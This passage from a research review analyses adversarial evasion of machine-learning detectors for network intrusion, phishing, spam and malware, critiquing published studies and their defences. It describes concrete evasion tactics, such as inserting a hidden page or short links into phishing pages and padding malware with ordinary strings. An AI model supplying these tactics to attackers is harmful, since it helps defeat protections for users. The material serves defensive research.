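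The failure on the original HIKARI-2021 fits this explanation. All but one of its 22 selected features describe timing, so the two feature sets hardly differ. The models also detected less than a quarter of the malicious flows before any attack. In the improved version, four of the 22 features describe something other than timing, and the new set added between 5 and 51 points.

How much the features helped depended on the model. Of the four models, the forest did best on the selected features of CIC-IDS2017 and worst on the selected features of the improved HIKARI-2021, while XGBoost did the opposite. With the timing features, the models looked similar mainly because nearly all of them failed completely.

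Training on altered flows could reduce that failure. On CIC-IDS2017, the retrained models detected 60% to 77% of attacked flows with timing features and 96% to 98% with the selected features. On the improved HIKARI-2021, they detected 16% to 69% with timing features and 73% to 74% with the selected ones. On the corrected CIC-IDS2017, however, the retrained forest did better with timing features, detecting 99.1% of attacked flows compared with 91.4% with the selected ones. The training examples came from a simpler version of the same attack, so other attacks might do more damage.

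Vitorino and colleagues chose features for their relevance rather than for how hard they are to change. A packet's payload size, for example, may help a model but be easy for an attacker to increase by padding. Their experiment shows that replacing a few features can affect robustness even when the total number hardly changes, but it does not identify which features were responsible.

### Scoring what an attacker can change

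The Perturb-ability Score rates flow features directly by how easily an attacker can change them in real traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, define it as the geometric mean of five parts:

$$\text{PS} = \sqrt[5]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5}.$$

- $p_1$ is 0 for protocol fields, addresses, port numbers and other values that the connection needs in order to work, and 1 otherwise.
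- $p_2$ depends on how many values the feature can take. It is 0 for one value, 0.5 for two, and rises in a straight line to 1 at 255.
- $p_3 = 0.5 + 0.5/2^k$, where $k$ is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- $p_4$ is 0 for features of the server's packets or of other connections that the attacker cannot influence. It is 0.5 if such a feature correlates with several features of the client's packets, and 1 if the attacker controls it directly or through one closely correlated feature.
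- $p_5$ is 0.5 for features such as means and standard deviations, which depend on the whole flow, and 1 otherwise.

If any part is zero, the score is zero and the feature counts as hard to change. A feature with a score of 0.87 or more counts as easy to change. This cut-off is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature with one part at 0.5 and the rest at 1 still counts as easy to change. For example, if the longest gap between the client's packets correlates with three other features, then $p_3 = 0.5625$ and the score is 0.89, so the feature is easy to change. A mean gap with the same correlations also has $p_5 = 0.5$, which lowers its score to 0.78 and puts it in the middle class.

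| Dataset | Hard to change | Middle | Easy to change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 25 | 4 | 18 | 47 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, improved | 38 | 19 | 31 | 88 |

The score supports two defences. Before training, the defender can delete the features that are easy for an attacker to change. Alternatively, the defender can replace them with a constant, such as the median from the training data. In a tree, a constant sends every flow down the same branch at each split on that feature, so the attacker gains nothing by changing it. Replacement works on a deployed model without retraining, although the model then has less information than it had in training. elShehaby and Matrawy tested both defences on a linear support vector machine, a random forest and two kinds of neural network, and report that detection stayed solid while evasion became much harder.

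Whether the defence works in practice depends on how much detection it costs and whether the ratings are right.

Some of the ratings are doubtful. The rule gives port numbers in general a score of zero. That makes sense for the destination port, since an attack on a web server has to reach the port where the server listens, but a client can usually choose its source port freely. The correlations are also an imperfect guide to what an attacker can influence. elShehaby and Matrawy measure them with Pearson's coefficient, which captures only linear relationships. Bytes per second is determined by bytes and duration but may correlate weakly with either. In staged traffic, two features may also correlate because of how the researchers ran the attacks. Li's random probing finds dependencies between features more directly.

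The correlation term $p_3$ is based on an attacker who follows gradients and struggles when they point two linked features in opposite directions. An attacker who slows everything down doesn't have this problem. elShehaby and Matrawy allow for this by never letting $p_3$ fall below 0.5, so correlations alone cannot move a feature out of the easy class. The score also leaves out the time or money a change would take.

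### Encoding and scaling

*Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples* (Sirait and Triwinarko) trained a random forest and XGBoost on two encodings of the same flows from ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The first used one-hot encoding, which produced 863 columns, and left the numeric features unscaled. The second numbered the categories of each feature within a single column, which kept the table to 38 columns, and standardized the features.

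They used ZOO and a genetic attack. The genetic attack keeps a population of 40 altered rows, combines and mutates those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct class, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. Its stated limit on the change to each feature was 0.1. The ZOO column gives results for the version of ZOO that accepts any wrong prediction.

| Model | Encoding | False alarms | Missed attacks | Success, ZOO | Success, genetic |
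|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | One-hot, unscaled | 1.67% | 0.23% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | Numbered, scaled | 0.52% | 0.07% | 5% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | One-hot, unscaled | 0.31% | 0.64% | 0.5% | 100% |
| XGBoost | Numbered, scaled | 0.31% | 0.45% | 80% | 100% |

The ZOO results are unreliable because the attack's slope estimates usually fail on trees. Sirait and Triwinarko also ran a targeted version that tried to make malicious flows look benign, and it never succeeded. With only two classes, any wrong prediction for a malicious flow is "benign", so the targeted and untargeted versions have the same goal on these flows. If the untargeted version evaded XGBoost 80% of the time, the targeted version's complete failure must come from its search, not from the model.

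Encoding made the largest difference under the genetic attack, whose success against the forest rose from 0% to 99.9%. Sirait and Triwinarko conclude that one-hot encoding is a practical way to increase robustness. The difference more likely arises because the same budget allows much larger changes in the scaled table. In the unscaled table, changing a byte count by 0.1 changes it by a tenth of a byte, which cannot cross a threshold halfway between two whole numbers. If byte counts have a standard deviation of a million, the same 0.1 in the scaled table is 100,000 bytes.

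Categorical features have the same problem. Switching categories under one-hot encoding changes two columns by 1 each, so a limit of 0.1 never allows it. If a single column instead numbers 500 equally common categories, its standard deviation is about 144, and a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves a flow by about 14 categories. A real attacker's options do not depend on how the defender encodes the categories.

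This doesn't explain why XGBoost failed under both encodings. Sirait and Triwinarko blame boosting, because many small contributions from its trees can add up. The attack may also have exploited values that no flow could have, such as 0.1 in a column that should hold only 0 or 1. Changing a 0 to 0.1 would cross a tree's threshold if it were very close to 0, but not if it were 0.5. Rounding the attacked inputs restored 28.9% of XGBoost's detections under one-hot encoding, more than in any other test, so some of the evasions probably relied on tiny changes.

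The paper also has inconsistencies that call for caution. The average change for the forest under one-hot encoding is 0.183, which appears to exceed the limit of 0.1. Two tables list different accuracies for XGBoost under ZOO with the scaled features, 20% and 5%. A cleaner experiment would test both encodings with and without scaling, and limit the attacker in bytes, seconds and permitted category changes.

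Encoding can still affect real attacks when it changes how an attacker's action appears in the table. Gimenez and colleagues give an example from EMBER, where an attacker may be unable to remove readable text from a program but can easily add more. Suppose a certain byte appears 300 times among 1,000 bytes of text. Adding 1,000 other bytes lowers its share from 30% to 15% but leaves its count at 300. Adding text can therefore lower this feature if the detector uses the share, but not if it uses the count.

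Combining columns can also improve robustness. If malware authors replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, the two separate counts change but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues tested a learned version of this idea by adding a layer in front of their neural network that forms weighted sums of EMBER features. They trained the layer so that the known attacks would not lower those sums. Without the monotone constraint, adding the layer raised robustness from 82.0% to 91.0% and AUC from 91.6% to 94.3%. The layer can also ignore features, so the gain may come partly from using different features.

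### The number of features

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports the largest experiment on feature count, which tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or all 123 features. They also varied in activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, and in whether they used dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, an iterative attack similar to PGD.

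Twelve features were too few for the best detection. With that many, the models had F1 scores of 0.960 to 0.978 on unaltered flows and missed 4% to 5% of attacks. With 30 features, every model had an F1 score of at least 0.995, and adding more made little difference.

Attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features grew from 30 to 123. But at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, they succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30. Deeper networks were easier to evade on average, while dropout had little effect.

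For logistic regression, the $\varepsilon$ needed for evasion is the margin divided by the total weight on controllable features, so extra features can help an attacker. Suppose a flow has a margin of 3 and each feature has a weight of 0.1. With 30 controllable features, evasion takes $\varepsilon = 1$. If the defender adds 93 more with the same weight and the margin stays at 3, it takes only 0.24. Adding features that the attacker can't change doesn't lower the required $\varepsilon$, and may raise it by increasing the margin. The number of features therefore matters less than how much weight the model puts on those the attacker can change. elShehaby and Matrawy let the attacker change all 123 features, so their experiment can't show how much the extra features would help a real intruder.

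Their experiment changes which features the model uses as well as how many. They ranked the features by how much each one's average differs between classes, so the larger sets contain the same strong features plus weaker ones. Training on many random sets of 30 features would help separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of their quality.

An earlier experiment has the same limitation. McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues, in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, trained a classifier to recognize distributed denial-of-service flows in CIC-IDS2017. They ran FGSM, removed the feature it changed most, retrained the model and repeated these steps. Accuracy under attack rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, with no loss on unaltered flows. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, cutting the set to about 50 features was enough to cancel the attack's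 effect. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the set had to be cut to about 20, and at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, cutting it to 20 was not enough.

McCarthy and colleagues' way of choosing features is questionable. Plain FGSM moves every feature by the same $\varepsilon$, so differences between features can come only from zero gradients, limits on their values or the units of measurement. None of these is a good guide to what an attacker can exploit. In a separate test, they added features in order of importance, and accuracy under attack peaked at 20 features. Adding flow duration as the 21st lowered it, and so did removing the 20th, the smallest packet from the server. Changing a single feature could therefore matter even when the number of features stayed almost the same.

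### Whether the gradient results show real robustness

elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time. Against deeper ReLU networks with all 123 features, they succeeded more than half the time, even though those networks had trained on attacked examples. This comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training all at once. It doesn't include a shallow network with 30 features that trained on attacked examples, which might have done better still.

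The apparent advantage of ReLU is the least convincing result. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is zero and a gradient attack may get no information about which way to move. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage to this effect, known as gradient masking. As with tree ensembles attacked by ZOO, a different kind of search may still find an input that evades the classifier.

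The finding about depth is less open to this objection, because deeper networks were also easier to evade within each activation function. The paper also reports that confidence dropped least in the deepest networks, and concludes that these networks make confident mistakes. The measurements don't support this conclusion, because the paper defines the drop as the fall in the probability the model assigns to the correct class. By that definition, a network that goes from confidently right to confidently wrong would show a large drop.

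Several tests could settle whether the recommended network is robust. An evaluator could run a search that doesn't use gradients, or transfer attacks from a similar network with a smooth activation function. An exact test may also be feasible. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an evaluator can write the search for an evasion as a mixed-integer program, as for tree ensembles. The network has only one hidden layer and 30 features, so a solver might be able to complete the search.

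Little of this carries over directly to the other model families. Logistic regression and tree ensembles have no hidden layers or activation functions, and making a tree deeper is different from adding layers to a network. The argument about feature count does apply exactly to logistic regression when the budget limits the change to each feature. In a tree ensemble, an extra feature matters only if the trees split on it, and the effects of small changes don't add up smoothly.

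The available results for trees show no clear effect of feature count. In Rajhans and Khawarey's tests, a random forest with 10 features was about as fragile under Square Attack as one with 83, although the datasets differed. Zaro's tree ensembles used 82 features and were almost impossible to evade. Deleting features from a forest without considering who controls them could remove the server-side ones that help protect it.

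## Varying features and models together in phishing detection

To show whether the model or the features matter more, researchers must vary both, training every model on every feature set and attacking every combination in the same way. Allagan and colleagues did this using a table of website features, while Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, used actual web pages. The two studies reached different conclusions about how much the model matters, mainly because their attackers work differently.

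### A table of websites with prices attached

Allagan and colleagues used UCI Phishing Websites, a public dataset of 11,055 sites, of which 4,898 are phishing. Each of its 30 features is coded −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if neutral and +1 if legitimate. They trained four models on three quarters of the sites and tested them on the other 2,764. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

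| Model, all 30 features | Accuracy | AUC | Phishing sites detected | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 0.979 | 90.0% | 5.2% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 0.993 | 91.3% | 2.1% |
| Standard gradient boosting | 95.3% | 0.990 | 93.2% | 3.0% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 0.995 | 95.3% | 2.5% |

The attacker can only raise a feature's value, which means removing signs of phishing. The price depends on the kind of feature.

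| Kind of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, forms, certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of registration, listing in Google | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic, PageRank | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A strict version keeps these base costs but prevents infrastructure features from reaching +1, on the grounds that a phishing campaign ends too soon for that to happen. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours.

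An exact shortest-path search finds each site's minimal evasion cost (MEC) by trying altered rows in order of increasing cost and stopping at the first one the model classifies as legitimate.

Suppose a site has a bad certificate (−1), neutral links (0) and a new domain (−1). With one unit, the attacker can make the certificate neutral or the links legitimate. With two, they can do both, or make the certificate fully legitimate (+1). Changing the domain age takes at least four. If the model accepts the site once the certificate is fully legitimate, and one unit isn't enough to evade it, the MEC is 2.

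Thirty features with three possible values each allow about $2 \times 10^{14}$ rows, but evasion usually required such a small budget that the search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. The search stopped if it found no evasion within a budget of 18.

### What evasion cost

The grid has three feature sets: all 30 features, seven surface features, and eight features that mostly describe infrastructure but include the certificate. Allagan and colleagues describe three more sets but give no robustness results for them. They attacked 300 phishing sites that all four models detected.

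Besides the median MEC, they report a robustness index. If $S(B)$ is the share of sites that the model still detects when the attacker has a budget of $B$, the index is the average of this share over budgets up to 18:

$$\text{FRI} = \frac{1}{18} \sum_{B=0}^{17} S(B).$$

| Features | Costs | Median MEC | FRI, logistic regression | FRI, forest | FRI, standard boosting | FRI, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
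| All 30 | Base | 2 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| All 30 | Strict | 2 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| 8 infrastructure-leaning | Base | 2 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| 8 infrastructure-leaning | Strict | 2 | 0.086 | 0.247 | 0.231 | 0.251 |
| 7 surface | Base | 1 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.044 |

All four models had the same median MEC in every row. With all 30 features, it was only 2, the amount needed to fully repair one surface feature.

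The attacks also concentrated on a few features. With all 30 features available at base costs, the three most frequently edited accounted for 82% (XGBoost) to 96% (logistic regression) of edits. For standard gradient boosting, the top three describe where the page's links point, the state of its certificate and where its forms send data.

Low editing costs only partly explain this concentration. In one test on standard gradient boosting, Allagan and colleagues multiplied the cost of editing surface features by four, making it equal to that of infrastructure features and higher than that of semi-domain ones. The median MEC rose from 2 to 8, but 82% of edits were still to the same three features. The model evidently relied on these features so heavily that the attacker had to change them even at the higher cost. Robustness therefore depends partly on what the model has learned to rely on, although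 Allagan and colleagues conclude that "feature economics" governs it.

The large gain in the fourth row required both strict costs and the switch to the eight features. Averaged over the three tree ensembles, the index was 0.087 with all features at base costs, 0.086 with strict costs alone, 0.097 with the eight features alone, and 0.243 with both. Switching to the eight features also lowered every model's accuracy on unaltered sites by 5 to 6 points.

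This gain came entirely from sites that the attacker could not disguise. The share of such sites was 18% for the forest, 17% for standard boosting and 19% for XGBoost. Their certificates already looked legitimate, so the attacker had to turn to other features. When a site's certificate was bad or neutral, fixing it was usually enough to disguise the site.

The published costs imply that disguising these sites depended on raising an infrastructure feature from neutral to legitimate. At base costs, the attacker could disguise nearly all sites for 4 units or less, and this is the only change within that limit that strict costs forbid. If 18% of sites go from an MEC of 4 to no evasion within 18 units, the index should rise by $0.18 \times 14/18 = 0.14$, and the forest's rose by 0.143. The whole gain therefore depends on the assumption that a phisher cannot, for example, raise a site's traffic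 from neutral to legitimate in time.

Logistic regression gained almost nothing from the same protection, and the attacker could still disguise every site. Allagan and colleagues attribute this to other easy paths across the linear boundary. One likely path is to raise an infrastructure feature from −1 to 0, which strict costs still allow. In a linear model, this has half the effect of raising it to +1, but it doesn't affect a tree that splits between 0 and +1.

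### Dividing the variation between features and model

A two-way split gives a rough measure of how much each choice matters. Write the index for feature set $i$ and model $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + r_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $a_i$ is how far the average for feature set $i$ lies from $\mu$, and $b_j$ is the same for model $j$. The remainder $r_{ij}$ is the interaction, which is large when a feature set helps some models much more than others. With $n$ feature sets and $m$ models, the squared deviations add up exactly:

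$$\sum_{i,j} (y_{ij} - \mu)^2 = m \sum_i a_i^2 + n \sum_j b_j^2 + \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2.$$

Dividing each term on the right by the total gives its share. Allagan and colleagues do not calculate these shares, but they publish the index values needed to do so.

| Options compared | Range of the index | Features | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three feature sets, base costs | 0.042–0.104 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
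| All 30 against the 8, base costs | 0.076–0.104 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| All 30 against the 8, strict costs | 0.075–0.251 | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| The same, without logistic regression | 0.075–0.251 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The first row appears to favour features, but most of its variation comes from the seven surface features, which a defender worried about evasion would be unlikely to choose. Without those seven, the features' share falls to 23% and the model's rises to 71%. Little variation remains, however, so the model's larger share doesn't mean that the choice of model made a big difference. The index ranges over only 0.028, and its 95% confidence intervals with all features extend about 0.01 to either side.

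At strict costs, a defender choosing among the three tree ensembles can ignore the choice of model and concentrate on the features. If logistic regression is also an option, a poor choice of model can cancel nearly all the benefit of the better features.

These percentages depend on the particular feature sets and models compared, so they don't measure how important features are in general. Including one very bad feature set raises the features' share, just as including one very bad model raises the model's share. Adding a model trained to resist these attacks could change every row.

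### How reliable the measurements are

The medians make the models look more alike than they are, because all costs are whole numbers and a median of 2 can hide different distributions. The index shows smaller differences. With all features at base costs, the forest's index is 0.016 higher than that of standard gradient boosting, which corresponds to about 0.3 units more per site on average. A two-way split of the variation in the medians would attribute 100% to the features in the first row of the table and would be undefined in the other rows, where every median is 2.

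Some of the published index values are lower than the formula allows. Every site in the test starts out detected, so $S(0)$ is 1 and the index can't be less than $1/18$, or 0.056, but the values for the surface features are between 0.042 and 0.049. The calculation must therefore have left out at least part of the term for a budget of zero. If it left out the same amount everywhere, the differences between values are correct and the split does not change. However, no simple correction seems to fit all the published values, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

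The effort assigned to changing each feature is a matter of judgement. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate from the surface group to the semi-domain group, the median MEC for standard gradient boosting rose from 2 to 3 with the eight features, but stayed at 2 with all 30 because the attacker used other surface features. Halving or doubling the effort assigned to semi-domain or infrastructure features also left the 30-feature median unchanged.

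The search may also underestimate how much change some evasions require. It can set any feature to 0, but some features have no middle value. Yuan and colleagues built a feature extractor with thresholds like those behind the UCI data, and it codes the use of a link-shortening service as either present or absent. Setting such a feature to 0 creates a row that no website could produce, and the search counts this as half the size of a real change.

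Logistic regression also had a higher false-alarm rate, flagging 5.2% of legitimate sites, about twice as many as the forest or XGBoost. Lowering its rate to match theirs would require a higher threshold for flagging a site, which would make it even easier to evade. The comparison therefore overstates the robustness of logistic regression relative to the other two models.

The exact search assumes that the attacker can test unlimited rows, but this assumption mattered little. With all features and a budget of 2, the models detected at most 8 percentage points more sites against a simpler search limited to 50 queries than against the exact search.

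A larger uncertainty is whether the results hold elsewhere. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as public certificate logs and visual similarity to a known brand. They also split the data into training and test sets only once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the 300 test sites, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models were retrained on other sites.

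### Cheap changes to real pages

Apruzzese and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN) on 35 features of the web address, on 22 features of the page's HTML, and on all 57. They used two collections of complete pages, δPhish (5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing) and a sample from Zenodo (2,000 of each), and retrained the models 50 times on different random splits. The table gives the average share of phishing pages detected without an attack, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

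| Model | Features | Zenodo | δPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Address | 95% (3.7%) | 24% (1.1%) |
| Logistic regression | HTML | 82% (14.4%) | 74% (1.8%) |
| Logistic regression | All | 96% (2.5%) | 81% (1.3%) |
| Random forest | Address | 98% (0.7%) | 45% (0.3%) |
| Random forest | HTML | 93% (2.5%) | 94% (0.6%) |
| Random forest | All | 98% (0.7%) | 97% (0.1%) |
| CNN | Address | 96% (2.1%) | 55% (3.7%) |
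| CNN | HTML | 88% (15.5%) | 81% (0.8%) |
| CNN | All | 97% (1.8%) | 93% (0.5%) |

The effect of removing a group of features depended on the dataset. Without the HTML features, the forest performed no worse on Zenodo but missed more than half of the phishing pages on δPhish.

The attacker in the main test never sees a detector's output. They guess that the detector uses the length of the address and the balance between the page's internal and external links, and they change both with a few lines of code. They replace the address with a short link. On δPhish, they also add 50 invisible internal links, and on Zenodo they rewrite the existing links so that the extractor does not count them. Apruzzese and colleagues applied these changes to 100 phishing pages that their best detector had caught.

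On δPhish with all features, the attack lowered detection by logistic regression from 86% to 36%. Detection by the forest and the CNN fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, logistic regression failed again, while the detection rates of the other two barely changed. Model choice therefore made a difference of more than 40 points on δPhish with the same features and attack, whereas Allagan and colleagues found hardly any difference between models on a fixed set of cheap features.

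The main reason is probably that one attacker searches for each model's weak point exactly, which leaves less room for models to differ, while the other guesses. The guessing attacker makes fixed changes, which work only if they happen to affect something the model relies on. Under the exact search with a budget of 2, three of the models with all features detected only 22% to 28% of the UCI sites. Under the guessing attack on δPhish, with similar effort, the forest and the CNN still detected about 80%. The comparison is rough because the data and features also differ.

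An attacker's guess can also make a phishing page easier to detect. On δPhish, replacing the address with a short link raised the detection rate from 56% to about 84% for the forest that used address features.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe some detectors as immune to their most realistic attacks, because a statistical test found no significant change for the forest on Zenodo (p = 0.22). This claim is too strong, since failing to find an effect over 50 runs does not prove that none exists. The result also applies only to one particular guess, and a better guess did far more damage.

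### A better guess

Yuan and colleagues, the same three researchers, later tried 24 new changes to the HTML that a phisher could make without access to the detector. The most effective was to insert a large page, hidden from visitors, into the phishing page. On δPhish, this lowered the forest's detection rate from 94.5% to 3.7% with all features, and from 94.7% to zero with the HTML features alone. Every model that used HTML features lost 68 to 95 percentage points. Detection on Zenodo also fell significantly.

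The forest's advantage over logistic regression in the first experiment was therefore mostly due to the weak attack. The new result is closer to that of Allagan and colleagues, because one easy change defeats all the model families once the attacker has found it. However, Yuan and colleagues selected the hidden page from 11 invisible changes after seeing how well each worked, and a phisher who gets no feedback might pick one of the others. Easily visible changes, such as a new font colour, had little effect on most models.

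Detectors that used only address features were necessarily unaffected by changes to the HTML. On Zenodo, however, altering only the address significantly lowered detection by the models that used only HTML features. Some of those features compare the page with its address, for example by checking whether the brand name in the address also appears in the page's title, so dropping the address columns still leaves information about the address in the table. Li's random probing of network flows was designed to catch this kind of hidden dependency.

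Yuan and colleagues also tested eight detectors from a security competition, which analyse only the HTML. Each detector estimated the probability that each of ten phishing pages was malicious. The hidden page lowered one detector's average from 0.91 to 0.02, while another's went from 0.81 to 0.82. Replacing letters with look-alikes had almost no effect on the first detector but lowered a third detector's average from 0.83 to 0.07. A defender who had tested only one of these two changes would therefore have ranked the detectors wrongly. Yuan and colleagues could only query the detectors, so we can't tell from the results whether the differences came from the models or from the features.

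Attacks that could write directly into the detector were not always stronger. On δPhish, two new attacks with this access lowered detection by at most 17 points for models that used only HTML features, while the hidden page lowered it by at least 68. Which model was more robust also depended on the attack. On Zenodo with all features, the forest withstood the original guessing attack better than the CNN, but the CNN was much more robust when the attacker changed the feature values directly. Combining changes to the page with changes inside the detector could reduce detection from 95% to zero.

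The short links also raise a doubt about the costs that Allagan and colleagues use, because the cost of changing an infrastructure feature depends on how the extractor measures it. A shortened address belongs to the shortening service, which has an old and well-visited domain. If the extractor doesn't follow the link, it measures that domain instead of the phisher's. Yuan and colleagues expected a short link to make the domain age, DNS record, PageRank and length of registration all look legitimate. Under the base costs, raising these four features from −1 to +1 would take 30 units, well above the maximum budget of 18, and the strict costs would forbid three of the four changes. A phisher using a shortening service can make the changes in seconds. The detector may still catch the page, because the short link is itself a warning sign and the page's own files now look external.

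## Removing cheap features or training around them

Removing the features that attackers can easily change worked in the malware tests of Gimenez and colleagues but helped much less in the phishing experiment, where the eight remaining features still included the certificate. Removal discards information, so it can help only because ordinary training relies too heavily on features that are easy to fake. A defender can instead keep the features and change the training.

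### Why removal can fail

A cheap feature is often a good predictor, because many attackers never bother to change it. Without the certificate column, a detector may miss phishers who leave a bad certificate in place. Lee, Ye and colleagues decided against removing features in *Building Robust Phishing Detection System* for a similar reason, which is that a model can't use a deleted feature.

Removing only some of the cheap features can make evasion easier. Suppose two cheap features, A and B, record nearly the same thing. A logistic regression gives each a weight of 1, and a phishing site has a margin of 1.5. An attacker who can change one of them from 1 to 0 lowers the margin to 0.5, and the model still detects the site. If the defender deletes A and retrains, B's weight rises to about 2 because it replaces both features. Changing B now lowers the margin to −0.5, and the model no longer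 detects the site.

An attacker may also get the same effect through a different feature. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) describes this problem. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", and a malicious script can display a file with any of several Unix commands. If the defender kept the column for "money" and dropped the one for "cash", the spammer can swap the words and the table no longer records the evidence.

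Even when the table has both columns, the usual distance wrongly counts this swap as two changes, because one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable words and don't count swaps within a group. On the Enron emails, this made evasion much easier, especially when the groups were large.

They then tested how many words a spam filter should use. They ranked 3,000 words by how differently they occur in spam and legitimate mail, and trained four kinds of classifier on the top 5 to 1,000. The attacker could make only a limited number of queries and change the message only so much, and sent the original if it found no evasion within those limits. The best number of words was typically larger under attack than on unaltered mail, even without substitution. A defender who chose the number using unaltered mail would therefore have removed too many words.

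elShehaby and Matrawy found the opposite for neural networks, probably because their attacker could shift every feature slightly. A spammer who pays for each changed word has more to change when the filter uses more words. This is the same trade-off as between sparse and even weights in a linear model.

Li and Vorobeychik's simplest proposed remedy replaces each group of interchangeable words with a single column that records whether any of them is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the row unchanged. On the Enron data, this often beat two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on another email collection, Ling-spam. It also depends on a complete list of substitutes, since an attacker can still evade the classifier by using a synonym missing from the list.

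### Choosing features for accuracy and evasion cost together

Ordinary feature selection looks for the columns that give the best accuracy on unaltered data. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, add the difficulty of evasion to the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \theta_k = m.$$

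Here $\theta_k$ is 1 if the defender keeps feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of features to keep. $G$ is the accuracy on unaltered data, $S$ is the average size of the smallest change needed to evade the model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $S$.

One version of the algorithm starts with no features. It tries each candidate in turn, training a model with that feature added, measuring the model's accuracy and attacking the model. It then keeps the candidate with the highest combined score and repeats until it has $m$ features. This takes a lot of computation, since choosing 100 words out of 500 means testing 45,050 candidate sets, with several training runs for each.

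Zhang and colleagues tested this on spam with a linear support vector machine, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, their method and ordinary feature selection did about equally well on unaltered mail, and theirs did significantly better under every attack. However, attackers who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even if they had only a substitute model to design the attack on.

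They also tested it on PDF malware, using counts of 114 keywords and a nonlinear support vector machine. The attacker could only add keywords. Detection under attack was usually higher with the new method, but few of the differences were significant when the attacker knew the model, and more were when the attacker had to use a substitute model.

In the PDF test, the algorithm mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot remove that evidence, so the selection in effect followed a useful rule about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying such a rule directly, by preferring features with low values in legitimate files, which would remove the need to simulate attacks. Another shortcut, judging a linear model by how even its weights are, failed because evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed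 for evasion across 200 classifiers.

The method has two limits for tabular detectors. First, $S$ counted changed words or added keywords in these tests and treated them all as equally difficult, although the objective would also work with a separate difficulty for each feature. Second, the search for evasions follows gradients, so it does not suit tree ensembles. The exact program for trees could replace the gradient search, but running a slow solver for tens of thousands of candidate sets would be impractical.

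Li and Vorobeychik had already combined selection with training for linear models. Their method chooses weights $w$ to minimize

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{benign}} \ell(-w \cdot x) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{malicious}} \ell\big(w \cdot F(x; w)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The loss $\ell$ is large for rows on the wrong side of the boundary, and $\alpha$ balances false alarms against missed attacks. $F(x;w)$ is the row the attacker would send in place of $x$ if the model had weights $w$. The last term pushes weights towards zero, which amounts to dropping features. Training therefore keeps an extra feature only if it helps enough against the adapted attacks to outweigh this penalty.

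The algorithm finds the best weights against a list of attacks, works out how attackers would respond to those weights, adds the new attacks to the list and repeats until the list stops growing. To keep this manageable, it groups the malicious messages into about 100 clusters. The solution may not be optimal, but it had a lower error under attack than every alternative on all three datasets. When attackers could make more queries, the trained model used more features.

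### Monotone constraints

A defender who knows that attackers can only add things can use a monotone detector, whose suspicion score never falls when the value of a feature rises. This requires every weight in a logistic regression to be non-negative. In a tree ensemble, training rejects any split that would give larger values a lower score, and limits the leaf values below each split so that they cannot reverse its effect.

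Suppose a detector adds 2 points for each suspicious string in a file, subtracts 0.5 for each ordinary one, and flags files with more than 1 point. Malware with two suspicious strings scores 4, but its author can lower the score to 1 and avoid detection by adding six ordinary strings. A monotone detector cannot subtract points, so adding strings never lowers the score. However, it can wrongly flag legitimate files that the first detector would pass. A legitimate program with one suspicious string and ten ordinary ones scores −3 on the first detector and 2 on the monotone one.

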